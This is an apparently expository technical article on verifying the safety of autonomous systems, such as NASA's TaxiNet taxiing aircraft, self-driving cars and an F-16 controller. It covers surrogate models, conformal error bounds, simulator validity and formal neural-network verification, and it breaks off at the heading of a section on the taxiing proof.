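Finer divisions need evidence from the runs, because the initial probability that a box splits falls with its depth in the tree. The slides on MARGInS give this probability as α(1 + D)^(−β) for a box at depth D. With α = 0.95 and β = 2, for example, it is 95% for the whole space, 24% for each half and 11% for each quarter.

Choosing runs in the light of earlier results is called active learning. Two older rules choose the point where the prediction is least certain, or the point that would most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole space. Yuning He, in *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis using active learning*, objects that both rules also explore thinly sampled regions far from any known boundary between success and failure. The replacement rule concentrates on the boundary. It codes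 success as 1 and failure as 0, so the boundary lies where the predicted value is 0.5, and it scores a candidate point by

I = ε² − min{ (y − 0.5)², ε² }, with ε = ασ

Here y is the uncertain prediction at that point, which the rule treats as normally distributed with mean ŷ and standard deviation σ, and α is a constant that sets the width of the band around the boundary (a different α from the one in the splitting rule). The score is zero if y lies more than ε from 0.5 and highest if y is exactly 0.5. Since y is unknown, the program uses the average of I over its possible values and runs the system at the point where this average is highest. With α = 1, three points would compare as follows:

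| Candidate point | ŷ | σ | Average of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the predicted boundary, partly explored | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.019 |
| Probably safe, hardly explored | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.051 |
| Predicted safe, with confidence | 0.98 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

These averages follow from the definition of I. The closed formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of σ in two of its three terms, so code copied from it would be wrong. The second row shows that the rule explores away from the boundary, provided the model's predicted uncertainty there is high, but it never chooses a point like the one in the third row.

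The whole procedure is then a loop:

1. Fit the tree to an initial set of runs.
2. Collect points whose predicted value is close to 0.5 and fit simple shapes, such as planes or spheres, to them.
3. Run the system at the point with the highest average score.
4. Add the result to the tree and go back to step 2, until the fitted shapes stop changing.

Experts in the field provide a collection of shapes that let an engineer read the result, and the program gives priority to the smallest set that covers all the boundary points. For ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, the MARGInS slides give one safety boundary as an equation in the time, the height difference and one other variable. The region inside the boundary, where the system is predicted to meet its property, is the safety envelope.

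### What "property checking" means in SYSAI

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, lists property checking among SYSAI's functions and describes it in one sentence, as support for automatic checking and analysis of safety and performance requirements. The summary of Yuning He's 2022 tutorial, *System and Safety Analysis with SysAI*, also lists it, with the taxiing aircraft as the example. *SYSAI for System Health Management*, by He and Schumann, adds an example property, that a battery-low alarm must always sound when the battery is weak and there is no overload.

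The slides on MARGInS, the older tool, describe how it is used. The user writes the property as a function that returns SAFE or UNSAFE for a run, chooses which variables to vary, starts the tool and examines the plot. In the example, the property is that an unmanned aircraft never enters a forbidden zone. MARGInS varied the aircraft's speed and bank angle and drew the boundary between combinations that kept it out of the zone and those that didn't.

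If SYSAI works the same way, the program decides the property exactly on each run, and the surrogate extends those verdicts to all other conditions. This is useful, but "checking" could suggest more. None of these sources explains how the tool would reach an overall verdict on a property containing "always", or how confident one could be in that verdict. An engineer who reads that SYSAI has checked a requirement should ask how many actual runs the map is based on and how they were distributed.

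### The maps of the taxiing aircraft

For the full TaxiNet system, NASA's researchers first varied the starting offset and heading. The surrogate used these two values to predict the largest offset in each run. The safety envelope for a given limit contains the starts whose predicted largest offset stays within that limit. At a small limit, the envelope contains only starts close to the centreline and nearly parallel to it. It grows as the limit rises, consistent with the jump in the success rate between 30 and 50 feet described earlier. To find out why starts to the left of the centreline did better at 40 feet, He and colleagues suggest examining the training images, the camera position and the controller design.

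Time of day also made a large difference. At a limit of 40 feet, the success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm and then fell sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to the shadow visible in the afternoon images, an explanation that agrees with the Berkeley experiment on shadows. The network was trained only on images taken at 9 am.

Based on this result, He and Schumann gave the monitor that watches the system in operation a rule that the aircraft may steer itself only between 9 am and 2.30 pm. Performance falls after 2 pm according to their paper and after 1 pm according to the earlier papers, so either way the rule permits taxiing when the system has already begun to fail. A rule based on clock time is also fragile because the shadow's position at a given time depends on the date, latitude and runway direction.

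Next, the researchers simulated camera faults by varying brightness and contrast. Every run started from the same position and heading and lasted 1,500 images. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up in the grass. The boundary between good and bad settings was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would either permit some bad combinations or forbid some good ones.

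One run labelled a failure ended where it began because the engine had run out of fuel. An aircraft that starts within the offset limit and never moves cannot exceed it, so the run should have satisfied the stated property. Whatever the reason for the label, a surrogate trained on it would learn that those camera settings are dangerous. A person spotted the anomaly on the plot, which would be harder with thousands of runs in ten dimensions.

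To imitate dirt on the lens, the researchers placed a black square, 10 pixels wide, at different positions in the image. The square had little effect in most positions, but it could make the aircraft fail in others, mainly near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel. The researchers suspect that the network uses the area near the wheel to find the centreline. These results hold for a single black square of that size, and larger spots, several spots or a translucent smear would each need further runs.

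The monitor also uses the dirt map. A conventional program detects obstructions on the lens, compares their positions with the map and computes a weighted risk. The monitor reacts if the risk stays high for some time. A simpler monitor that reacted to every spot would raise many false alarms, because most spots are harmless.

### A pocket that 500 runs miss

The dirt experiment also shows how a surrogate can go wrong. An image of 360 by 200 pixels has 72,000 possible positions for the centre of a spot. Suppose, hypothetically, that the aircraft fails when the centre lies in one patch of 8 by 9 pixels and succeeds otherwise. The patch contains 72 positions, or 0.1% of the total. If an engineer trains a surrogate on 500 runs with the spot at random positions, the probability that every run misses the patch is

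(1 − 0.001)^500 = 0.61

In that case all 500 runs pass. Their largest offsets might lie between 0.5 and 1 m and vary gradually across the image. Any smooth function fitted to these offsets will predict values in the same range inside the patch. The surrogate therefore predicts that the system is safe everywhere, and even a thorough check of the surrogate will find no violation.

Testing the surrogate on held-out runs gives little protection. Another 500 random runs will also miss the patch with probability 0.61. Even if exactly one hits it, the surrogate will have predicted 499 of 500 verdicts correctly, an accuracy of 99.8% despite its error on the patch. A regular grid of 500 positions, 25 across and 20 down, can also miss the patch, which fits between points spaced 14.4 pixels apart in one direction and 10 in the other. For a 95% chance of hitting the patch at least once, the engineer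 needs 2,995 random runs, which take more than six days at three minutes each.

The surrogate's uncertainty estimate may not reveal the patch where the aircraft always fails, because it is calculated from the same 500 runs. If all the runs passed, the data give no basis for splitting a tree, so the whole image may remain one box. A standard estimate of the failure probability in that box is 1/502, or 0.2%. This is reasonable as an average over the image, since the true figure is 0.1%, but the tree assigns the same 0.2% to every position in the box, including those in the patch. Keeping many trees does not help much, because they are all fitted to the same runs and tend to give similar estimates.

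A Gaussian process, another common surrogate, calculates its uncertainty from the distance to the nearest runs and how quickly the results change with distance. It usually estimates that rate of change from the runs themselves. If 500 results vary gently, the estimated rate is low, and so is the uncertainty at positions between them. That uncertainty is too low if the system behaves differently in a patch that the runs missed.

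Concentrating runs on a known boundary can make a separate sensitive patch harder to find. Suppose the same image also has a large sensitive area near the horizon, and the program spends 100 runs on random positions and 400 along the edge of that area. Only the 100 random runs can hit the separate patch, and the probability that they all miss it is 0.90. The program will draw the edge of the large area very precisely and meet its stopping rule, because the fitted shapes no longer change. *Bayesian Statistics and Uncertainty Quantification for Safety Boundary Analysis in Complex Systems* promises statistically sound estimates of the shapes' parameters from few runs, but an accurate radius for one circle gives no information about a second circle that no run has touched. The older rules that Yuning He rejects for sampling far from the boundary are better suited to finding that second circle,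 and a cautious engineer would reserve some of the runs for random positions.

### Where an unverified surrogate is useful

The time a surrogate saves is often assumed rather than measured. NASA's taxiing papers state that SYSAI needs few runs, but they report neither the number of runs nor the surrogate's error, so a reader cannot work out how much time the tool saved or how much accuracy was lost. The MARGInS slides compare active learning with random sampling for the model of the 747 and conclude that active learning shows the boundary much more clearly, but this is a judgement from two plots. In measured comparisons, searches with Synthify were typically three times as fast.

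A surrogate's error matters less when an actual run follows each prediction, as in the searches with Synthify. So even a rough map of the boundary is helpful during development. TaxiNet's developers, for example, could investigate the difference between left and right starts and confirm it with a few dozen runs on each side.

Thresholds for a monitor need more care, because an error in the unsafe direction goes unnoticed until the system is in use. An engineer can use the surrogate to choose a threshold and new runs to test it. For example, He and Schumann approximate the safety envelope by a simple shape such as an ellipse and require the aircraft to start inside it. An engineer could fix the ellipse, draw 688 new starting positions and headings at random from inside it, and run them all in the simulator. If every run passes, the failure probability for starts drawn in this way is below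 1% with 99.9% confidence. This conclusion does not depend on the surrogate's accuracy, because the surrogate was used only to choose the ellipse.

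## When a verdict on the surrogate holds for the system

Testing an ellipse with new runs uses the surrogate only to decide where to look. An engineer can also make the surrogate part of the argument. This means checking it under every condition in a region, measuring how far its predictions are from the margins of actual runs, and carrying the verdict over to the system. The argument has four premises, in which d is a number in the units of the margin and ε is a small probability:

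1. The surrogate's predicted margin exceeds d under every condition in the region.
2. For a randomly drawn condition, the predicted and actual margins differ by at most d with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Conditions in use follow the same distribution as the conditions of the calibration runs, which measured that difference.
4. The system in use behaves like the one that produced the calibration runs.

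It follows that the system satisfies the property in use with probability at least 1 − ε. If a prediction is above d and the actual margin is within d of it, the actual margin must be positive. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, give the reasoning as a chain of inequalities. With ρ for the actual margin, f for the predicted one and a threshold of zero, it reads

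P(ρ > 0) ≥ P(ρ ≥ f − d) ≥ P(|ρ − f| ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose a surrogate for the taxiing aircraft never predicts an offset above 1.1 m for starts in some region. With a limit of 1.5 m, the predicted margin is at least 0.4 m. If d is 0.3 m and ε is 5%, the aircraft stays within the limit in at least 95% of runs. If d is 0.5 m, we can't reach a verdict this way, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the aircraft.

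The middle step of the chain is stricter than necessary because it also counts harmless errors, where the actual margin is far above the prediction. Measuring only how much the surrogate overestimates the margin gives the same conclusion, often with a smaller d.

The first premise concerns only the surrogate, so a program can check it without running the system again. Li and colleagues use a small neural network as the surrogate and apply existing proof tools to it. Searching for the lowest prediction with an optimiser is less reliable, because the optimiser may stop at a local minimum and report a value that is too high. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) shows that the argument still works if the optimiser's estimate of the minimum is deliberately low.

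### How calibration runs give the error bound

Split conformal prediction supplies d for the second premise:

1. Fit the surrogate to one set of runs.
2. Draw n further runs from the same distribution and record the surrogate's error on each.
3. Sort these errors and let d be the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

This works because the error of one more run from the same distribution is exchangeable with the n calibration errors, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 values is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. With probability k/(n + 1) it is among the k smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration error. The choice of k makes this probability at least 1 − ε, and ties between errors can only raise it.

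With 199 calibration runs and a target of 95%, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so d is the 190th smallest error. The nine larger errors could be any size without changing d.

The derivation does not assume that the surrogate is accurate or that its errors follow a particular distribution. A poor surrogate has a large d, so the first premise usually fails. But the surrogate must not be trained on the calibration runs. A regression tree with a single run in each box reproduces its training runs perfectly, so errors measured on those runs would all be zero.

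A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration runs, because with 18 the bound would be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which does not exist. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) write in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, an extended version of the paper by Fan and colleagues, that the method can potentially give the required guarantee with any number of samples. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, it can give a 95% guarantee only if the interval is infinitely wide.

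The 95% is an average over the random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. For a particular set of calibration runs, the true coverage may be higher or lower. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) note in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift* that this coverage varies from set to set according to a beta distribution. For the 190th of 199 errors, the distribution has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and about 46% of calibration sets have a true coverage below 95%. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence that the coverage is at least 95% has to use the second-largest error instead of the tenth-largest.

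### A small dangerous subset

The bound also averages over conditions. If it rains in 10% of runs, a 95% bound on the error holds even if the surrogate is wrong by more than d in half of the rainy runs, as long as it is right in all the dry ones. The aircraft could then fail in half of all rainy runs. In the earlier example of dirt on the lens, the aircraft always failed when the dirt was in a patch that covered 0.1% of the image, and a bound that allows 5% of runs to be wrong would still hold if the surrogate missed fifty such patches.

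A bound has marginal coverage if it holds with the stated probability on average over all conditions, and conditional coverage if it holds with that probability under each condition. Qin and colleagues say that their method provides only marginal coverage and that conditional coverage is hard to achieve without assumptions. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that when conditions vary continuously, no method can provide conditional coverage for every possible system and still give intervals of useful width.

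The reason is similar to the problem of the missed patch. If the area around an exact starting position is small enough, almost no set of calibration runs will include a start inside it. Two systems that differ only in that area will therefore nearly always produce the same calibration data, and the method will return the same interval for both. The margin inside the area could be anything, so an interval that is right for every such system has to be unboundedly wide.

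Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every subset that contains at least 1% of conditions. One way to get it is to require 99.95% marginal coverage. Errors then exceed d in at most 0.05% of all runs, so even if all of these runs fell in a subset with 1% of the total, they would make up at most 5% of it. Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. Requiring 99.95% coverage takes at least 1,999 calibration runs, with d equal to the largest error.

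Guarantees for subsets chosen in advance require far fewer runs. An engineer worried about rain can calibrate on rainy runs alone, and 19 of them are enough for a 95% bound in rain. This does not protect against failures in subsets nobody has thought of. Covering those requires outside knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly the margin can change between conditions.

### Bounds for separate regions

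Fan and colleagues apply the argument to each region separately. Their program draws runs at random, fits a surrogate for the STL margin to half of them and calculates d from the other half. It labels the region safe if the lowest prediction minus d is positive, and unsafe if the highest prediction plus d is negative. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats this on each part, until the parts are too small to split.

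The program can split a region in half at random or at the point where a Gaussian process is least certain. On a standard test problem, a weak car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the second rule needed 364 regions instead of 457. Qin and colleagues report these results for a lane-keeping system controlled by a neural network and for the simulated flight controls of an F-16 fighter, as percentages of the volume of conditions examined:

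| Property | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping: the heading error stays within its limits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane keeping: the car settles near the lane centre within 2 seconds | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16 in level flight: no stall | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| F-16 pulling up: the nose does not rise too fast | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground: no crash | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |

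"Safe" here means that at least 95% of runs in the region should have the property, so a safe region can contain failures. The result in the last row agreed poorly with a dense grid of simulations. Qin and colleagues explain that the margin varies irregularly with the starting angles and that the surrogate tends to fit the negative points, which are the majority. They say more runs per region would be needed.

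The way the program selects regions is also a problem. The conformal guarantee applies to a region fixed before its runs are drawn, whatever verdict follows. But the program examines hundreds of regions and labels only those where the interval lies entirely above or below zero. Suppose the failure rate were 10% in every region. With 50 calibration runs each, about 3% of the regions would show no more than one failure and could be labelled safe, all of them wrongly. Splitting a region and trying again creates more opportunities for wrong labels. Dividing the error allowance among the regions would solve this, but each region would need more runs.

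The experiments with simulated diabetes patients have too few runs for the stated guarantee. The program used ten runs per region, which leaves five for calibration. The largest of five errors gives a bound at the 83% confidence level, and five errors are too few to give any finite bound at the 95% level. For a patient who eats five meals a day, the program labelled all conditions safe at the 95% level, but dense sampling apparently found 6.6% of them unsafe, according to a table in the 2020 paper by Fan and colleagues.

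### Collision-free with 99% probability

Li and colleagues tested LAV, a self-driving system that uses neural networks, in the driving simulator CARLA. The property required the car to stay at least 0.1 m from other road users. The tests covered five scenarios, such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian crossing, each at two locations. The conditions included eight weather settings and the speeds and distances of the other road users. The surrogate, a network with three layers of 100 neurons, predicted the smallest distance in each run.

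For d they took the largest error in K random runs. Their formula for the number of runs is

ε ≥ (2/K)(ln(1/η) + 1)

where η is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. With ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, K must be at least 1,582. The zero-failure formula gives 688 for the same guarantee, because an error above the largest one in the sample can be treated as a failure. The surrogate is then "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the 99.9% confidence and "approximately" to the fact that up to 1% of conditions may have larger errors. A favourable verdict means, with 99.9% confidence, that the car is collision-free with a probability of at least 99% in a scenario such as emergency braking. This method later became the tool QuantiVA.

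Li and colleagues' program measures the error after each round of training, for up to ten rounds, and stops when d is small enough. If it uses the same evaluation runs each time, the 0.1% must be divided among ten surrogates, which raises the zero-failure number to 917. The guarantee still holds because 1,582 exceeds 917, provided that the evaluation runs are not also used for training.

Only three of the ten variants received a favourable verdict, one of the two with emergency braking and both of those with a pedestrian walking ahead. The other braking variant shows the effect of a large d. Li and colleagues list a counterexample with a predicted distance of 5.5 m, which would be ample. But d was 6.9 m, so the method could not exclude a collision.

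In one of the pedestrian variants, d was at first 13.4 m because of one abnormal run among 3,000. In that run, LAV stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason, so the distance to the pedestrian was much greater than the surrogate predicted. Li and colleagues discarded the run and retrained the surrogate, d fell to 0.71 m, and the variant passed. Strictly, the guarantee then covers only runs without this fault. Counting only overestimates of the distance would have avoided the problem, because the surrogate underestimated the distance in this run. The fault still matters for another property, since a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

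### Checking the calibration runs directly

Every calibration run has an actual margin, so an engineer could ignore the surrogate and count how many runs pass. Suppose all 199 pass. If exactly one of 200 exchangeable runs fails, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the first 199 pass and the last one fails is at most 1/200. Conformal prediction with the largest of the surrogate's 199 errors gives the same bound, because the next error exceeds it with probability at most 1/200. Using the 190th smallest error instead weakens the bound to 1/20.

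The surrogate argument can also lead an engineer to overlook known failures. If the surrogate predicts a margin above d for a run that violates the property, its error on that run is greater than d. Nine of the 199 errors can be greater than d, so an engineer can declare a region safe at 95% even though nine of its calibration runs failed. The engineer should report any such runs with the verdict.

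For the F-16's pull-up, Qin and colleagues compared their intervals with direct estimates of the margin's low and high quantiles and of its tail risk. With at least 100 runs per region, the two approaches gave different verdicts in at most 2.5% of regions. With 50 or fewer, they differed in up to 71%, although that figure is only five of seven regions. Qin and colleagues add that the training runs may miss a rare unsafe point, in which case the surrogate's lowest prediction is too high. A direct estimate may then be more cautious because it uses the margins themselves.

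For a single property under a single distribution, counting passes in sampled runs is simpler than using a surrogate and gives a guarantee at least as strong. The surrogate is more useful for finding where the system fails. It shows where to draw the boundaries between regions, but each region still needs its own runs before a guarantee applies.

A surrogate that predicts whole traces can also be reused for new properties. For each calibration run, Hashemi and colleagues scale the errors to make them comparable, then record the largest error in any signal at any time step. The resulting d defines a band around each predicted trace that contains the entire actual trace with probability 1 − ε. If every trace in the bands has a property, the actual trace has it with at least that probability. Ten such properties hold together with at least the same probability, even if the engineer thinks of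 some of them later. Stored traces can also be checked directly against new properties, but then the allowed probability of error has to be divided among the properties.

Using a single number per run also requires far fewer calibration runs. With 12 signals and 100 time steps, separate bounds would split a 5% allowance among 1,200 values, and each bound would need at least 23,999 calibration runs.

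### Saving expensive runs

A surrogate can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an average. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami estimated how far the water level in a simulated pumping system strays from its target on average. They wanted the estimate to be within 2% of the true average with 98% probability. Direct simulation took about 60,600 runs and six hours. With a surrogate, they used 1,000 runs for training and about 4,500 to measure its error, which took 32 minutes in all. The two estimates were 0.147 and 0.148.

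The saving is real, but the guarantee assumes that the surrogate's relative error is unrelated to the size of the true value. Esposito and Picchiami measure the surrogate's average relative error and treat it as an upper limit on the relative error of the surrogate's average. Suppose the true value is 0.1 in 99% of scenarios and 10 in the rest, and the surrogate is exact except that it predicts 5 instead of 10. Its average relative error is 0.5%, but its average is 0.149 instead of 0.199, which is 25% too low. The result also concerns an average, not the probability of a failure.

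Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in a 2023 paper of that name, corrects the average itself. To estimate a failure rate on the road, an engineer first measures the failure rate in many simulated runs. The engineer then pairs each of a smaller number of real runs with a simulation of the same conditions, and adds the average difference, real minus simulated, to the simulated rate.

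Suppose a car fails in 10% of 200 real runs. These runs alone give a 95% interval of about 4.2 percentage points either way. Adding 10,000 more simulated runs narrows this to about 2.5 points either way if simulation and reality disagree in 3% of the pairs. Getting the same precision without the simulator would take about 570 real runs. If simulation and reality disagree in 12% of the pairs, however, the basic method gives a wider interval than the real runs alone.

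The method helps little when failures are very rare. If all 200 pairs agree, the estimated correction is zero, but we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below 1.5%. The real failure rate could therefore be almost 1.5 points higher than the simulated one. If all 200 real runs passed, they alone would support the same 1.5% limit on the real failure rate.

### When use differs from calibration

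The third premise fails if conditions occur with different frequencies in use than in calibration. For example, an engineer who samples fog density evenly will calibrate on as many runs in dense fog as in light mist, but few roads have dense fog as often as light mist. If no condition is more than w times as common in use as in calibration, the failure probability is at most w times ε. If ε = 1% and w = 5, the guarantee falls from 99% to 95%.

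The guarantee is for parameters drawn at random from a safe region, so relying on it is riskier when the parameters are chosen deliberately. Qin and colleagues suggest that when a supervisory controller sets the system's parameters, the safe regions could serve as conditional contracts, under which the system is safe as long as the controller stays inside them. But a controller that always picks the same point could pick one of the 5% of points at which the system fails, and the system would then fail every time.

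Hashemi and colleagues allow for a shift between the simulator and the deployed system. One measure they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the shift is at most 3 percentage points, a bound that holds in 98% of simulated runs holds in at least 95% of real ones. With 199 calibration runs, d is then the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th. Their formula, which is part of a more general method, is slightly more conservative and gives the 197th. No finite bound is possible if the shift is as large as ε, so a 99% guarantee requires a shift of less than one percentage point.

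Total variation doesn't reflect how large a difference is. Suppose a simulator without random noise puts every trace 1 cm too far to the left. No simulated trace then equals the real trace from the same start, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of traces is 100%, the maximum. The surrogate's errors may hardly change, though, so it makes more sense to measure the shift in the errors, as Hashemi and colleagues do in their experiments.

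The "real" system in those experiments is the simulator with changed parameters, and Hashemi and colleagues fix the permitted shift in advance. They find that a bound calculated without an allowance for the shift may fall short of its target on the changed system. To check that the shift is within the permitted amount, they use 300,000 trajectories, which are easy to generate with a simulator. A developer with a few dozen runs on a test track could not measure the shift to within one percentage point.

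With so few real runs, it is better to calibrate on them directly. The derivation of d allows the training and calibration runs to come from different sources, so a surrogate trained on thousands of simulated runs and calibrated on 19 track runs has a 95% error bound for the track. The bound holds even if the simulator is poor, although d will then be large. It applies to ordinary roads only if the track runs are representative of them.

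### From the simulator to the track

The same test can give different results in different simulators. Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. Tests in both simulators exposed weaknesses in the system, but a test could lead to a safety violation in only one of them, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator.

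Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulation with reality in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used Scenic and VerifAI, the tools from the Berkeley study of TaxiNet, to simulate a pedestrian crossing in front of a car driven by the Apollo software. They then repeated selected tests with a real car and a dummy pedestrian at a test site in California. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

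These figures support using a simulator to choose track tests, since the simulated failures led to real ones more often than not, but they are weaker support for replacing track tests. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If those are the actual counts, the exact 95% intervals are 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%. The team also chose the tests to include safe, marginal and unsafe cases, so the percentages do not estimate how often simulation and reality would agree in ordinary driving. There is no comparable evidence for the taxiing aircraft, because none of the TaxiNet studies included a real aircraft.

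### What regulators require of a simulator

Rules for automated vehicles accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

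The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more detailed. It covers five qualities of the whole chain of simulation tools: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle's intended operating conditions. The manufacturer must document the assumptions, limits and uncertainties, look for programming and numerical errors, and compare the results with physical tests. The UN's drafts for a broader regulation on automated driving systems take a similar approach.

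These rules address the fourth premise more directly than most of the research does, because they require comparisons with physical tests. The manufacturer proposes how to measure agreement between simulation and reality and what thresholds to meet, and the approval authority assesses the proposal; the rules prescribe no single figure. A threshold on average agreement would have the same weakness as marginal coverage, because a simulator can be accurate in most conditions and still be wrong in heavy rain. An authority could therefore ask for separate comparisons in the conditions that matter most. In each condition, 19 randomly drawn pairs of real and simulated runs would be enough for a 95% bound on the difference between their margins.

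## What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof shows that a property holds for every behaviour of a stated model, including one-in-a-billion cases and those an adversary would choose, whereas all the earlier guarantees allowed a small share of runs to fail and assumed that conditions arise at random. However, a proof requires a model that a program can analyse as a whole, and the conclusion holds only for that model.

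### Covering infinitely many inputs

No program can try every number between −1 and 1, but it can calculate with the whole interval at once. Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Over that interval, h₁ runs from 0 to 2 and h₂ from 0 to 1. The largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives an output of 2, and the opposite combination gives −1, so every output lies between −1 and 2. Since the upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, the calculation neither proves nor refutes the property.

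These bounds are loose. In fact y stays between 0 and 1, because it equals x + 1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. The calculation combined h₁ = 2, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be zero or less, because it did not account for both neurons having the same input x.

Splitting the interval reduces the damage:

| Input x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y | y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
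| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |

The three proved pieces cover the whole interval, so the property holds for every x in it. But splitting does not always finish. Where x is positive, a piece of width w gives an upper bound of 1 + w on y, so this method could never prove that y is at most 1, however small the pieces.

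A better method, linear bound propagation, keeps x in the calculation. It encloses each operation between two linear functions of its input and then combines them. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses this method for its proofs. Here h₁ is exactly x + 1, while h₂ lies above the line x and below the line (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1 and y ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. These bounds are exact without any splitting. The choice of line matters, because the flat line 0 also lies below h₂ but only gives y ≤ x + 1, which is 2 at the right-hand end. Current tools therefore search for good slopes before splitting.

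### Following the loop

For a closed-loop system, the program starts from a set of states and computes an enclosure, which is a set containing every state the model can reach one step later. It then repeats this from the enclosure. If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, no run of the model can reach them. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no run reaches.

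The bounds are loose at every step, as in the two-neuron example. Suppose the aircraft is in a box with offsets from 5.00 to 5.17 m and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, about the size of box that Katz and colleagues use, and the network's estimates are perfect. The steering law gives angles from −4.03 to −3.70 degrees. A steering angle held for one second changes the heading by almost exactly its own value, since the speed and the wheelbase are both 5. Katz and colleagues add the smallest angle to the smallest heading and the largest to the largest, which puts the next heading between −4.03 and −3.23 degrees. The true range is −3.83 to −3.44, about half as wide, because an aircraft with a larger heading error also steers back harder.

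The program then marks every box of a fixed grid that the new range touches and continues from all of them, which enlarges the set again. Cai and colleagues reduce both errors by analysing the network and the motion equations together, and by treating two or three steps of the loop as one calculation before returning to the grid. Starting from a single box, the original method reached 55 boxes after two steps. Analysing network and motion together reduced this to 40, and combining two steps reduced it to 25. Combining steps as well took 3,955 machine-hours for the whole grid, compared with 51 for combining only the network and the motion.

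Such a calculation can cover unlimited time. If one step does not change the enclosure, later steps will not change it either, so no run can ever leave it.

### Limits on any algorithm

In 2017 Guy Katz (not the Katz who wrote the taxiing proof), Clark Barrett and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network in which each true-or-false variable is an input and the output can reach a target value only if the puzzle has a solution. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the argument and showed that the problem remains this hard for networks with only one hidden layer.

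The result concerns the hardest networks of this kind and does not imply that a particular network is hard. The small TaxiNet has 32 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, giving up to 4.3 billion combinations. Over a small box of states, however, most of the ReLUs are always on or always off, so the program has to consider both options only for the rest.

For neural networks that use smooth functions such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, no one knows whether an algorithm can always decide such properties exactly. Omri Isac and colleagues showed in 2023 that this problem is equivalent to an open question Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with exponentials. Even without an exact method, a tool can enclose tanh between straight lines and prove properties that hold with some margin.

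Over unlimited time, the problem becomes undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that a network that receives its own output as input can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a loop ever reaches a given state could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible. The result assumes exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. If the number of steps is fixed and the motion is piecewise linear, the loop unrolls into an ordinary ReLU network and the problem is decidable. Even where the general problem is undecidable, a property of a particular system can sometimes be proved over unlimited time, as it was for the taxiing aircraft.

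### The taxiing proof

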